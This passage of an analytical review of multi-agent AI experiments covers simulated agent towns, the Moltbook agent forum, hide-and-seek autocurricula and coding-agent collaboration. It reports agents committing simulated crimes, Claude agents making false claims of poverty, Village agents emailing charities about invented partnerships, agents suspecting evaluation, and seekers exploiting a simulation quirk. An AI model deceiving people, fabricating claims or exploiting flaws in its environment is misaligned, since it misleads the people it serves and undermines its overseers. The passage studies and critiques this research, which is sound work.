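| Grok 4.1 Fast | None, after about 4 days | 183 | Few proposals before the collapse |
| GPT-5-mini | None, within 7 days | 2 | No votes |
| All four models | 3 of 10 | 352 | The most votes, and the most dissent |

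Angelo (2026) reported the main figures in the *Fortune* article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, including the 98 per cent approval in the Claude town and the 683 crimes in the Gemini town. The company ran more than the five simulations the article describes. It ran each version several times, without stating how many, and published one run of each that it considered representative. Akkil and colleagues say that the numbers varied between runs but the general outcome did not.

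One run can show that an outcome is possible, but it gives little evidence of how likely it is. At the 95 per cent confidence level, a single collapse is compatible with any chance of collapse above 5 per cent. If *n* independent runs all collapse, that lower limit rises to 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 37 per cent for three runs and 74 per cent for ten. The ten agents in a town don't count as ten independent observations, because they react to one another. In the Grok town, for example, one punch within hours of the start brought immediate retaliation, and five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day. Akkil and colleagues therefore don't rank the models. They also used cheaper models rather than each company's best.

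The prompts partly shaped these results. Every agent's prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, although it adds that physical violence is criminal. The conflict mediator agent is instructed to "manufacture productive conflict". The constitution requires everyone to vote, which may account for some of the civic activity in the Claude town. The voting rules may also have raised that town's 98 per cent approval rate. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its author supported it, and the 58 proposals received 332 votes, an average of 5.7 each. If voting closed once a proposal passed, agents who disagreed may often not have voted.

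No crimes were counted in the Claude town, but its agents did make false statements. Akkil and colleagues checked what agents said against the record of credits and confirmed 18 false claims of poverty there, more than in any other town. In a typical case, an agent that still had credits told several others that it had none and would shut down.

Emergence AI concludes from the mixed town that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The detailed figures only slightly support this. The two Claude agents there took 8,168 actions, of which three were violations. One agent committed all three in retaliation against a Gemini agent that had twice burned down its home, which is not enough to show a learned norm. The Grok agents changed far more, and for the better, with violations falling from 4.6 per cent of actions in their own town to 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues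 count 237 violations in the mixed town, fewer than the announcement's 352. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237, and the third committed three. All three ran the same model, so role, history or chance must have mattered too.

Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime in the mixed town may have levelled off because the agents began to show restraint. A simpler explanation, given in the announcement, is that seven of the ten agents had died.

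The agents in the five towns created more rules than tools. The Claude agents added 32 articles to their constitution, but agents across all five towns created only two new tools, which they used nine times.

### What simulated towns leave out

The four questions from the beginning separate these environments as follows.

| Environment | Who sets the goals? | Who chooses the partners? | What persists? | What can agents reach outside? |
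|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | Researchers assign characters, agents plan their days | Agents, among the town's residents | Each agent's record of events and conclusions | Nothing |
| Project Sid | Researchers set the scene, agents take up roles | Agents, among other players | The game world and memories, for a few hours | Nothing |
| *TerraLingua* | Agents, under the need for food | Agents, among those nearby | Artefacts and a short private note | Nothing |
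| AI Village | Organisers, with occasional free weeks | Organisers choose the group, agents whom to address | Memory files, chat history, documents and websites | Almost anything a person can do online |
| Emergence World | Researchers assign roles, agents choose projects | Agents, among ten residents | Memories, laws, posts and credits | News and web searches |

Unlike Moltbook, simulated towns have no strangers and no owners who can change an agent's instructions or model overnight. Each run of Emergence World began with the same ten residents and gained no others, so the runs cannot be used to study how a group treats newcomers. Akkil and colleagues say their platform can also stage phishing, prompt injection and sudden shortages, but their comparison of the five towns did not include such attacks.

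Harm is also easier to recognize in a town, where theft and arson are separate commands described as criminal. On the internet, an agent can do damage with an ordinary action such as sending an email, as when agents in the Village emailed charities about partnerships they had invented. The pressures also differ, since an agent at work does not starve but may have a deadline, a budget and an owner who wants results.

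Agents may also treat a town as fiction. Even in the Village, where emails reach real people, Tekofsky reports that agents in late 2025 increasingly assumed they were in training or under evaluation, and Gemini 3 Pro gave the date as a day "in this simulation". An agent whose prompt places it in an "agent civilization" has more reason to assume its situation isn't real, and may burn down a library because that seems to fit the story. Its behavior there is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave with access to someone's bank account.

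## What happened on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?

Moltbook is an internet forum where only AI agents may post, comment and vote, but people can read. Matt Schlicht, who had an AI assistant write the code, launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it on 10 March for an undisclosed sum. Within days of the launch, agents were posting about their own consciousness, announcing a religion with crustacean symbols and publishing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk spoke of the early stages of the "singularity", the supposed point at which AI begins to improve itself. Researchers have since tried to find out how much of this the agents did on their own, and whether they influenced one another at all.

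### How the forum works

Moltbook is designed like Reddit. An agent posts in a topic community, called a submolt, and other agents vote the post up or down, comment on it and reply to one another's comments. The votes an agent receives add up to a score called karma.

A person must set up an agent before it can join, and most of the agents run on the OpenClaw framework. Li (2026) explains in *The Moltbook Illusion* that two files shape an agent's behavior on the site. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, and SKILL.md, which Moltbook provides, tells it how to take part. OpenClaw wakes the agent at set intervals, in a cycle called the heartbeat. The agent looks at some posts, decides whether to write anything and goes dormant again. According to Li, SKILL.md tells agents to wait at least four hours between visits, although Schlicht has described visits about every 30 minutes. An agent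 can also reply immediately when another agent mentions it.

The agents could choose whom to interact with, but they mostly replied to whatever appeared in their feed. In Li's data, 86 per cent of first contacts between two agents took place under a new post with fewer than ten upvotes, and under 1 per cent began with a mention. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated in about 1 per cent of cases, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in human social networks.

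### How many agents took part

| What the figure counts | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Registered agents, as the site claimed | 2,895,874 | 6 June 2026 |
| "Human-verified" agents, as the site claimed | 206,839 | 6 June 2026 |
| Owners of the 1.5 million agents then registered | About 17,000 | Early February 2026 |
| Agents that posted or commented at least once | 184,909 | 27 January to 6 October 2026 |
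| Agents active in the busiest week | About 124,000 | Launch period |

The number of registrations is a poor measure of activity. In early February, the 1.5 million registered agents averaged 88 per owner, and an owner could add more with a simple script. "Human-verified" presumably means that an owner has claimed the agent through a post on X. This identifies a person responsible for the agent, but that person might still be dictating everything it posts.

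The last two figures come from *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), which collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. The number of agents that ever wrote anything is about 6 per cent of the number of registrations claimed in June. The forum was still running in early October, with roughly 10,000 new posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day. However, the number of weekly active agents had fallen to less than a tenth of its peak, and only a few tens of new agents started taking part each day.

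### How much the agents did by themselves

People could also post on the forum directly. Reece Rogers, a journalist at *Wired*, did so by copying the commands an agent would send. Until Moltbook fixed it, a security flaw also let anyone who found it post as any agent. The site later added a puzzle to keep people out, but a person can pass it by having a language model solve it. Owners could also tell their agents what to write, and *The Verge* linked several prominent accounts to people with something to promote.

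Even an agent that nobody prompted could be repeating what people had written. The computer scientist Simon Willison argued that the agents were acting out scenarios from their training data, which includes forum threads and science fiction. Moltbook's skill file also suggested topics, such as something "you helped your human with today". Before the forum's first outage, at the end of January, 17 per cent of the content Li examined referred to "my human".

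Li (who is not one of the Li and colleagues who studied socialization) tried to separate human influence from autonomous activity by timing. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, and an owner who steps in should disturb the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation,

CV = *s* / *m*

where *m* is the average time between an agent's posts and *s* is the standard deviation of those times. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. The data covered 55,932 agents over 14 days, but only 9,838 of them had the five posts that the method needs. Of these, 15.3 per cent came out as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and 29.9 per cent as unclear.

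Regular timing is a demanding test, because a heartbeat makes an agent's visits regular but not its posts. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, the coefficient of variation of its posting intervals is √(1 − *p*), which is below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three visits in four. At *p* = 0.5, an agent acting without human help would score 0.71 and count as unclear. Interruptions can raise the score even more. An agent that posted every four hours except for one 44-hour outage among its 20 intervals would score about 1.45 and count as human-influenced, unless the calculation left the outage out. Conversely, posts that an owner prompted on a schedule would look like the result of a heartbeat.

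Li had no set of agents known to be autonomous or human-run, so the main check was that outage. Moltbook went offline on 31 January, and afterwards every owner had to log their agents in again. Li reports that 87.7 per cent of the agents posting in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, and concludes that human-run agents returned first. But the paper also reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9 per cent between 3 and 6 February because heartbeat agents returned before people did, which contradicts that conclusion. The dates are also doubtful, because the paper describes a 44-hour outage but gives start and end times about 68 hours apart. Li and colleagues counted 19,753 active agents on 2 February, a day before Li's restart date, so the six hours that Li examined may not have been the first six after the restart.

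Li also looked for the first post on each of six topics that had drawn worldwide attention. The first posts on consciousness, the crustacean religion and cryptocurrency promotion came from agents with irregular timing. The first anti-human manifesto came from an agent in the unclear range. However, such content fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of posts after the outage, which Li takes as a sign that people had been keeping it going. The phrase "my human" came from the skill file, and the origin of talk about secret languages remained unclear.

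None of the six topics began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this is weak evidence of human staging because only 15.3 per cent of the 9,838 agents were classed as "autonomous". Only four of the first posters had a usable timing record, and four agents drawn at random would have included no "autonomous" ones about 51 per cent of the time (0.847⁴). People probably did stage some of the famous posts, as other investigations also found, but the 15.3 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how many agents acted alone.

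Scripted commenting is one kind of human influence that is easier to recognize. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in Li's initial sample, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, they typically did so 12 seconds apart, which suggests that they were scripted.

### Li, Li and Zhou's test of socialization

Li and colleagues studied whether taking part in the forum changed what agents wrote. They analyzed 290,251 posts by 38,830 agents, made up to 8 February. They converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for posts with similar meanings. They then compared posts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

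After the opening days, the average of all posts across the forum on one day was almost identical to the average on any other, while individual posts remained very different from one another. New words and phrases kept appearing and old ones kept dropping out. The forum had therefore not turned into an echo chamber. But a stable average doesn't require any social process. If a third of each day's posts are about code, a third about philosophy and a third about cryptocurrency, the average will stay the same even if no agent ever reads another's post.

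The next test concerned semantic drift, the change over time in what a single agent writes about. For every agent with at least ten posts, the researchers averaged the embeddings of the first half and of the second half and computed

*D* = 1 − cos(early average, late average)

Agents drifted modestly and in different directions. They were as likely to move away from the forum's overall average as towards it. The most active agents drifted least, partly because an average of 50 posts is less affected by chance than an average of five.

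Drift alone doesn't reveal its cause, so Li and colleagues tested whether agents wrote more of what others had rewarded. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. Then they checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the first group and away from the second. With *d* for distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, the measure is

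NP = [ *d*(next, bottom) − *d*(current, bottom) ] − [ *d*(next, top) − *d*(current, top) ]

As an invented example, suppose the distance to the low-scoring posts grows from 0.30 to 0.35 and the distance to the high-scoring posts shrinks from 0.30 to 0.22. NP is then 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13. A positive value suggests that the agent adapted to the votes.

An agent can also move closer to its popular posts by chance. To see how often that happens, the researchers shuffled the scores among the ten posts, which kept the texts and their order but broke any link with the votes, and repeated the calculation. The real results centred on zero and nearly matched the shuffled ones, so the votes made no visible difference.

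The last test for individual agents compared their writing before and after they commented on a post. If *p*\* is that post, the change is

Δ = average similarity of the next 20 posts to *p*\* − average similarity of the previous 20 posts to *p*\*

For comparison, the researchers ran the same calculation with random same-day posts that the agent had not commented on, to account for topics that the whole forum took up at once. The results again centred on zero and looked much like the comparison. A version based on phrasing instead of meaning gave similar results.

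No lasting leaders emerged either. A handful of agents held central positions in the network of comments on any given day, but these agents changed from day to day. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential members or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received recommendations that referred to real accounts or posts.

These tests are well designed because each compares the agents' behavior with what would be expected by chance. Still, they cover only 12 days and only the most prolific agents. The average author in the data wrote seven or eight posts, but the commenting test requires 40, or more than three a day. Most agents also had little feedback to learn from. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of the same early period, found a Gini coefficient of 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes, where 0 means everyone has the same amount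 and 1 means one member has everything. For an agent with hardly any votes, the difference between its "top" and "bottom" posts means very little.

An average can also hide rare but strong effects. If one comment in a hundred raised the similarity of an agent's later posts by 0.2, the average would rise by only 0.002, too little to see in a chart. The results therefore rule out that agents generally had a strong influence on one another's topics, but some agents may have strongly influenced a few others.

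### Evidence that votes did matter

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, conclude instead that social rewards pull agents away from their stated personas. Using a month of data, they compared the personality description on each agent's profile with its posts before and after its most upvoted post. In 71 per cent of 9,214 agents, the later posts resembled the description less, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

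They did not repeat this calculation with shuffled scores, so posts may have moved away from the descriptions regardless of votes. Similarity generally fell over the first seven days of activity, perhaps because many agents began by introducing themselves. Also, 57 per cent of all posts were machine-readable messages for creating a cryptocurrency token, most of them from a burst around 9 February. An agent that started posting these messages after its most popular post would count as having drifted. The descriptions were also a poor baseline for measuring drift. Feng and colleagues set a similarity threshold that only 5 per cent of random pairings of content and description exceeded, and just 5.8 per cent of posts exceeded it when compared with their own author's description.

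Their evidence on norms is more suggestive. When token messages flooded submolts devoted to other subjects, agents complained about them in 305 of the 886 posts there that discussed them. Such complaints indicate an expectation about how others should behave, which is part of what makes a rule a norm. But agents could have learned from human forums that people complain about spam, and posts alone cannot show whether they already had that expectation or acquired it on Moltbook.

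### Why human-like statistics do not show learning

The forum's statistics resemble those of human communities in many respects. De Marzo and colleagues found that most posts receive little attention while a few attract enormous discussions, and that a few submolts hold most of the activity. Interest in a post fades roughly in inverse proportion to its age, as it does on Twitter. The clearest difference is in upvotes. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many (upvotes grow with the number of comments to the power 0.79). De Marzo and colleagues tested several explanations, including downvotes and the author's standing, and none accounted for the difference. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the number of links grows with the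 number of members much as in human networks, although the links form a different structure.

De Marzo and colleagues removed posts that spam accounts had flooded. These were under 1 per cent of posts but had about half of all stored comments. Agents that acted for their owners remain in the data because nobody can identify them reliably, so the statistics describe a mixture of software and people.

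Even perfect data on how comments are distributed across posts would not show whether any agent had learned anything. Suppose two identical posts have one comment each, and each new comment goes to one of them with a probability equal to that post's share of the comments so far. In the long run, every split between the two is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one post ends up with more than 90 per cent of the comments. A post that gets ahead tends to attract more of the later comments, even though the posts are equally good and no agent remembers or improves anything.

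Real agents can produce such patterns in a similar way. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied agents that gathered on a public wiki. Its model, in which newcomers either start a page or pick one at random from the latest edits, reproduced the uneven crowding of the wiki's pages. Copying does not necessarily help, however. In the search game of *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), language-model agents copied more than people did, but the correlation between how much an agent copied and how well it scored was only 0.25, compared with between 0.87 and 0.90 for two standard search algorithms.

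### Moltbook as a place to learn

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, examined more directly whether agents exchanged knowledge. Using 231,080 posts and 1.55 million comments, they compared the forum's first three weeks with communities where people teach one another. Some posts contained useful knowledge, such as one agent's description of how it had built a skill that turned a doctor's daily medical newsletter into a podcast for the drive to work. In the first phase, practical posts like this drew more comments than any other kind.

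The conversations were less promising. Agents made about nine statements for every question, even though questions received more comments. On Moltbook, 93 per cent of comments replied to the original post rather than to another comment, compared with 50 to 70 per cent on Reddit. Chen and colleagues call this a "parallel monologue". Their sample probably exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because the site supplied only the first 100 comments on each post, and early comments are more likely to reply to the post. But the pattern also held in the final week, when few posts had more than 100 comments.

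Posts received an average of 31.7 comments up to 6 February, 8.3 in the following three days and 1.7 in the week after that. Part of the first drop probably reflects the end of the scripted flood that Li describes, since the median stayed at four comments. In the last period the median fell to zero, so more than half of the posts received no answer. Moltbook had deleted about 57,000 posts by then, most of them spam, but this did not revive the discussion. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents returned to their main work as the novelty faded. Since most agents visit when their software prompts them to, a more accurate explanation may be that owners lost interest and switched the visits off.

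An agent can read a useful post without replying to it, so a lack of dialogue does not prove that the agents learned nothing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure whether the agents learned.

### What a study of posts could miss

All of these studies use public text, but an agent's knowledge may change without affecting what it posts. Suppose the café agent from the earlier example reads on Moltbook that the wholesaler's site requires dates with the year first. It corrects its ordering script, saves a note and goes on posting about poetry as before. Its orders now succeed, so it has learned something useful from another agent. Its measured semantic drift would still be zero because its posts haven't changed, and so would the effect of commenting because it never commented. Copying a skill file would be just as hard to detect from public text.

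Changes to an agent's instructions are also hard to detect from outside. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an agent's behaviour depends mainly on its SOUL.md file and much less on social feedback, which fits the inertia that Li and colleagues found. However, an agent with permission can edit the file itself, and a forum post might give it a reason to. Such an edit could change how the agent treats its owner's email without changing what it posts about on the forum. Even if its topics did change, an observer couldn't tell whether the agent or its owner had edited the file.

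The tests also miss short-lived influence. *Got a Secret?* (2026), a study of privacy among agents, points out that agents can be influenced by a community's norms without adopting them, just by reading others' messages. An agent might reveal something private in a thread where others are doing so and then write its next 20 posts as usual.

Li and colleagues removed any post that appeared verbatim more than 1,000 times. This keeps spam from dominating the averages, but it also excludes posts that spread widely through exact copying.

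To find out whether agents learned from Moltbook, researchers would need access to the agents themselves. They could compare an agent's memory and skill files before and after its visits, or let a random half of a group read the forum and then give the whole group the same tasks. None of the Moltbook studies described here did either, so they don't show whether reading the forum made any agent better at its work.

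## Do agents become more capable by learning from one another?

The Moltbook studies measured what agents posted rather than how well they performed tasks, so evidence about ability has to come from other research. In experiments from 2019 and 2021, agents trained against one another in simulated games and discovered strategies that nobody had taught them. More recently, researchers have compared language-model agents working alone on programming problems with groups of agents that shared notes, code or a forum. The groups often did better, but most of these experiments cannot show whether this was because the agents learned from one another or because the groups had other advantages.

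### The argument that learners need other learners

In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) imagine the board game Go without an opponent. A single player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. Once a second player places white stones, that solution stops working, and the game becomes one people have studied for thousands of years.

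The argument they build on this example starts from the premise that a learner eventually exhausts any fixed source of experience. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2023) later extended the argument. An algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, an early step towards quantum physics, could not have predicted the result. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem because a learner produces new data whenever it tries something. But in a small, unchanging world, the learner soon settles on what works and repeats it, so its data stop being new. Researchers can build more worlds, but this takes as much labour as designing video games. Leibo and colleagues call this bottleneck the "problem problem".

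The next premise is that other learners keep posing new problems. When one agent finds a better strategy, its opponents' old strategies work less well. The opponents adapt, which changes the problem for the first agent. The resulting sequence of challenges is called an autocurriculum. Each agent only tries to do well and explores because its old strategies no longer work, so an autocurriculum doesn't require curiosity.

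New problems need not be harder or more useful than old ones. If one player of rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, the opponent learns to play paper, the first player switches to scissors, and the opponent answers with rock. Each strategy always beats the one before it, but the fourth is the same as the first. Learners can also forget how to beat strategies they once defeated. Developers therefore usually train a game-playing system against varied older versions as well as the latest one.

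To conclude that endless change leads to progress, we must also assume that some forms of social life preserve innovations and let others build on them. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues call the result compounding innovation, and in biology they find it where several processes work together. Competition among strangers pushes individuals towards unused resources. Lasting relationships make it worthwhile to cooperate and to imitate successful neighbours. Larger units, such as bodies and human institutions, coordinate their members and divide labour among them. Leibo and colleagues stress the long cultural memory of humans and cite evidence that a large population is less likely to lose a skill through an accident, such as the death of the only person who has mastered it.

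The argument depends mostly on the premise that agents become more capable by learning from one another, and this premise has the least support from experiments with AI. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues concede that current multi-agent algorithms "still fail at compounding innovation". They note that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, skilled players end up with a small set of strategies that beat one another in a cycle. Imitation spreads only behaviour that some agent already has, and where inventing takes a lot of effort, imitators may outcompete inventors until there is little left worth copying. Even successful coordination has a drawback, since the parts of a larger organism tend to become simpler over time. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that a system combining all these processes is more likely to succeed, but this is a conjecture drawn mainly from biology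 and human history.

Language-model agents seem well placed to preserve innovations, because they already have language and can copy a text exactly. However, Liu's chains of notes stopped improving after about five games because the agents added so few new facts.

### Hide-and-seek and XLand

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known autocurriculum, which came from a game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI. One to three hiders and as many seekers moved around a simulated space with walls, and with boxes and ramps that they could drag and lock in place. At each moment, the hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers' score was the reverse. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of each round, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Neither side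 earned points for touching a box or a ramp.

Six strategies appeared in turn as the agents trained.

| Strategy | Rounds played when it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | About 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the space | About 110 million |
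| Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the shelters | About 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps, but a seeker could use a locked ramp to get onto a box and then "surf" it across the floor. This worked because a quirk in the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they were not on the ground.

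The experiment shows that competition can lead agents to skills that nobody specified or rewarded directly, but also that this depends on the environment and the training setup. All the strategies used the few kinds of object that the designers supplied. When Baker and colleagues varied the layout less, fewer strategies appeared, and when they trained on much smaller batches of experience, the agents never learned to lock the ramps.

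The skills carried over to other problems only to a limited extent. On several tests of abilities such as navigation and construction, agents trained in hide-and-seek learned faster or ended up better than agents trained from scratch or trained to seek novelty, though Baker and colleagues say the differences were not drastic. The agents were also less social than the game suggests. In the main experiments, a single network controlled both teams and learned from all the players' experience, so it was in effect practising against itself. Agents with separate networks went through the same six stages but needed more training.

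DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) later tested more directly whether such training leads to general ability. Each task in its simulated environment, XLand, combined a game, a world and a set of other players. Goals ranged from simply standing near a purple cube to seeing an opponent without being seen. Over five generations of agents, software adjusted the tasks to keep them neither too hard nor too easy for the current learners. Each agent in the last generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million distinct tasks.

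DeepMind then tested the agents on games and worlds it had kept out of training, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents earned at least some reward on every computer-generated test task except a few that even a person could not have solved. They tended to experiment with objects until something worked. After 30 minutes of further training, they could adapt to complex new tasks that untrained agents failed to learn at all.

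This is better evidence of general ability than the progress in hide-and-seek, because the test games were new to the agents. It is weaker evidence for learning from others, because both the other players and the software that generated games and worlds made the tasks more varied, and the overall results don't show how much each contributed. DeepMind says this kind of learning can continue only as far as the range of possible environments and the agent's network allow.

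### Progress from set tasks

One objection is that AI models improved greatly through 2026 without any society of agents. Developers trained them on human writing and then used reinforcement learning on tasks that people had set, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programs that had to pass a test. The premise about fixed data applies only loosely to this method, because every attempt at a problem produces new data, and developers can keep adding problems or, as in XLand, generate them with software.

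Defenders of the argument can reply that rapid progress does not show where progress will stop. Suppose ability starts at 1, at first almost doubles every year and eventually levels off at a ceiling *K*, according to

*x*(*t*) = *K* / ( 1 + (*K* − 1) · 2⁻ᵗ )

Ability after three years is 7.5 with a ceiling of 100 and 7.9 with a ceiling of 1,000, a difference too small for most measurements to detect. After ten years, the values are 91 and 506.

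The reply is sound, but it gives no reason to think the ceiling is near. Neither Leibo and colleagues nor Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues estimate how capable a model could become before set tasks ran out. Interaction may also have a ceiling, as it seems to have had in hide-and-seek. A developer deciding how to spend a training budget would benefit from comparing agents that practise with one another to agents trained on set tasks with the same amount of computing.

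The recent experiments with language-model agents test whether a group of agents can preserve and use what its members find. The agents' weights stay fixed, so the experiments cannot show whether competition would train better models.

### A journal and a social feed for coding agents

In *AI Agents with Human-Like Collaborative Tools*, Reed, Sugimura and Zangari (2025) had coding agents solve 34 Python exercises from a public benchmark. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Some had a shared team journal that they could search by meaning, some had a feed of short posts that they could filter by tag, some had both, and a comparison group had neither. The instructions invited agents to write in the tools, browse them or ignore them as they pleased.

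Each team with tools went through the exercises twice. On the first pass its journal or feed started empty, and on the second it held everything from the first. With three repetitions, this came to 1,428 attempts. The table shows the change in average cost per attempt relative to agents without tools. "Hard" problems are those on which agents without tools spent well above the average.

| Tools | Sonnet 3.7, all 34 problems | Sonnet 3.7, 6 hard problems | Sonnet 4, all 34 problems | Sonnet 4, 4 hard problems |
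|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal, first pass | −1.9% | −15.5% | −3.9% | −30.9% |
| Journal, second pass | −7.8% | −27.8% | −9.0% | −40.0% |
| Feed, first pass | −2.3% | −39.4% | +23.2% | +7.8% |
| Feed, second pass | +3.1% | −21.5% | +12.5% | −8.6% |
| Both, first pass | +52.1% | −21.9% | +27.2% | +0.1% |
| Both, second pass | +14.6% | −15.2% | +29.1% | +5.2% |

Across all problems, the journal saved a little money, the feed had mixed effects, and having both tools always cost more. On the hard problems, most arrangements saved money, especially for Sonnet 3.7. The effects were larger under a stricter definition of "hard", but very few problems met it. With both tools on the second pass, Sonnet 3.7 needed 56.5 model calls per problem instead of 92.0, based on four problems. An empty feed raised Sonnet 4's costs by 16.9 per cent, based on six attempts at two problems, and cut Sonnet 3.7's by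 45.7 per cent.

The tools made agents cheaper and faster but not clearly better at solving the exercises, though Reed and colleagues say that the tools helped agents to "punch above their weight". Agents without tools already solved 98 or 99 per cent of the exercises, which left almost no room for improvement, and agents with tools solved between 95 and 100 per cent.

The savings on hard problems are probably overstated as well, because the researchers picked the problems on which agents without tools had spent the most, then measured the savings against those same attempts. An attempt can be expensive because the problem is hard or because the agent happened to start down a wrong path. If all 34 problems were equally hard, the "hard" ones would be those with the unluckiest attempts, and new attempts would tend to cost less even without tools.

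Luck cannot be the whole explanation, since two problems, one about scoring a bowling game and one called "forth", were on both models' lists of hard problems. But on the 28 problems outside its hard set, Sonnet 3.7 spent roughly 30 per cent more with an empty feed than without tools. This would happen if the feed helped only with difficult work, but also if the hard labels partly reflected luck. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by using one set of attempts to choose the hard problems and another to measure the savings.

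A repeat one month later, after Anthropic's service had changed and costs had risen sharply, also gives reason for caution. On the hard problems, the saving from an empty feed fell from 39 to 12 per cent for Sonnet 3.7, and the saving from a filled journal fell from 40 to 2 per cent for Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 now did best with both tools, a combination that had raised its costs the first time. The repeat supports only the general claim that some tools sometimes save money on difficult problems, although Reed and colleagues regard it as a sign that the effects are robust.

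### Writing or sharing

Even if the savings are real, they may not come from the agents learning from one another. An agent may benefit just from writing about a problem, as programmers sometimes solve one by explaining it aloud to a rubber duck. One Sonnet 3.7 agent failed for five rounds on a game with a hexagonal board, then wrote out which cells counted as neighbours and solved the problem two rounds later. An agent without a journal needed 15 rounds.

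The agents wrote 1,142 journal entries and read 122, and they wrote 1,091 posts and read 600. Reed and colleagues infer that writing accounted for much of the benefit, though they do not claim to have proved this. The counts alone are weak evidence, since reading one good entry could save more work than writing ten.

In the first pass on the hard problems, Sonnet 4 agents whose journal started out empty read no entries, yet they cost 30.9 per cent less to run than agents without tools. Other agents' discoveries cannot explain that saving. It must have come from writing in the journal, from the instructions that accompanied it, or from chance, including which problems happened to be chosen.

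Sharing may account for some of the further savings on the second pass, when a filled journal raised Sonnet 4's savings from 30.9 to 40.0 per cent and Sonnet 3.7's from 15.5 to 27.8 per cent. But the second pass repeated the same 34 problems, so the notes could contain the answers. One agent, working on a logic puzzle about who drinks water and who owns a zebra, searched the feed, found a post that named both people, and immediately wrote a working solution. Reusing an answer like this saves effort, but it does not make an agent better at new puzzles. The feed's contents may even have hindered Sonnet 3.7, which saved less with a filled feed than with an empty one.

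A follow-up experiment could give some agents a private journal that the software erases after each problem, and others a shared journal with notes on different problems. If both groups did equally well on new problems, writing would be enough to explain the benefit.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

In August 2026, Anthropic tested larger groups by asking 45 agents running on its model Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents all had the same prompt, and each had its own virtual computer. They could talk on a shared forum and check one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic had other agents search independently, each in an assigned part of the code.

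The table shows how many tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) each search used. The last row is an estimate based on Anthropic's statement that roughly half of the group's findings were outside the core code.

| Search | Flaws found | Tokens | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents, core code only | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |
| Coordinating agents, anywhere | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
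| Coordinating agents, core code only | About 133 | 27 million | About 4.9 |

The coordinating agents found about three times as many flaws for the same amount of computing. However, they could search anywhere, while the independent agents had instructions to search the core directories of each project. When Anthropic counted only flaws in those directories, it judged the two methods comparable. The estimate in the table still favours the group somewhat, but with only 21 findings from the independent agents, chance could account for much of the difference.

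The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, and Anthropic calls them largely complementary. But those 12 were more than half of the 21 flaws the independent agents found, so adding their results to the group's would raise the total only from 266 to 275.

During the search, agents in the group built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that such coordination will eventually outperform independent search. It may already have helped, for instance by keeping agents from searching the same place twice. But the group found new flaws at a roughly constant rate, and one might expect a group that was accumulating knowledge to speed up. The agents may have been improving while the remaining flaws became harder to find, but one couldn't tell this from the total. To measure the effect of the forum, Anthropic would need a third set of agents that could search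 anywhere but not communicate.

### Building a game together

Agents that look for flaws depend little on one another, because one agent's oversight doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic's game-building trial was more demanding. Groups of agents had to create a text-based fantasy game under three different prompts, each group working for 12 hours with a forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic compared groups of 10 to 80 agents running on five models.

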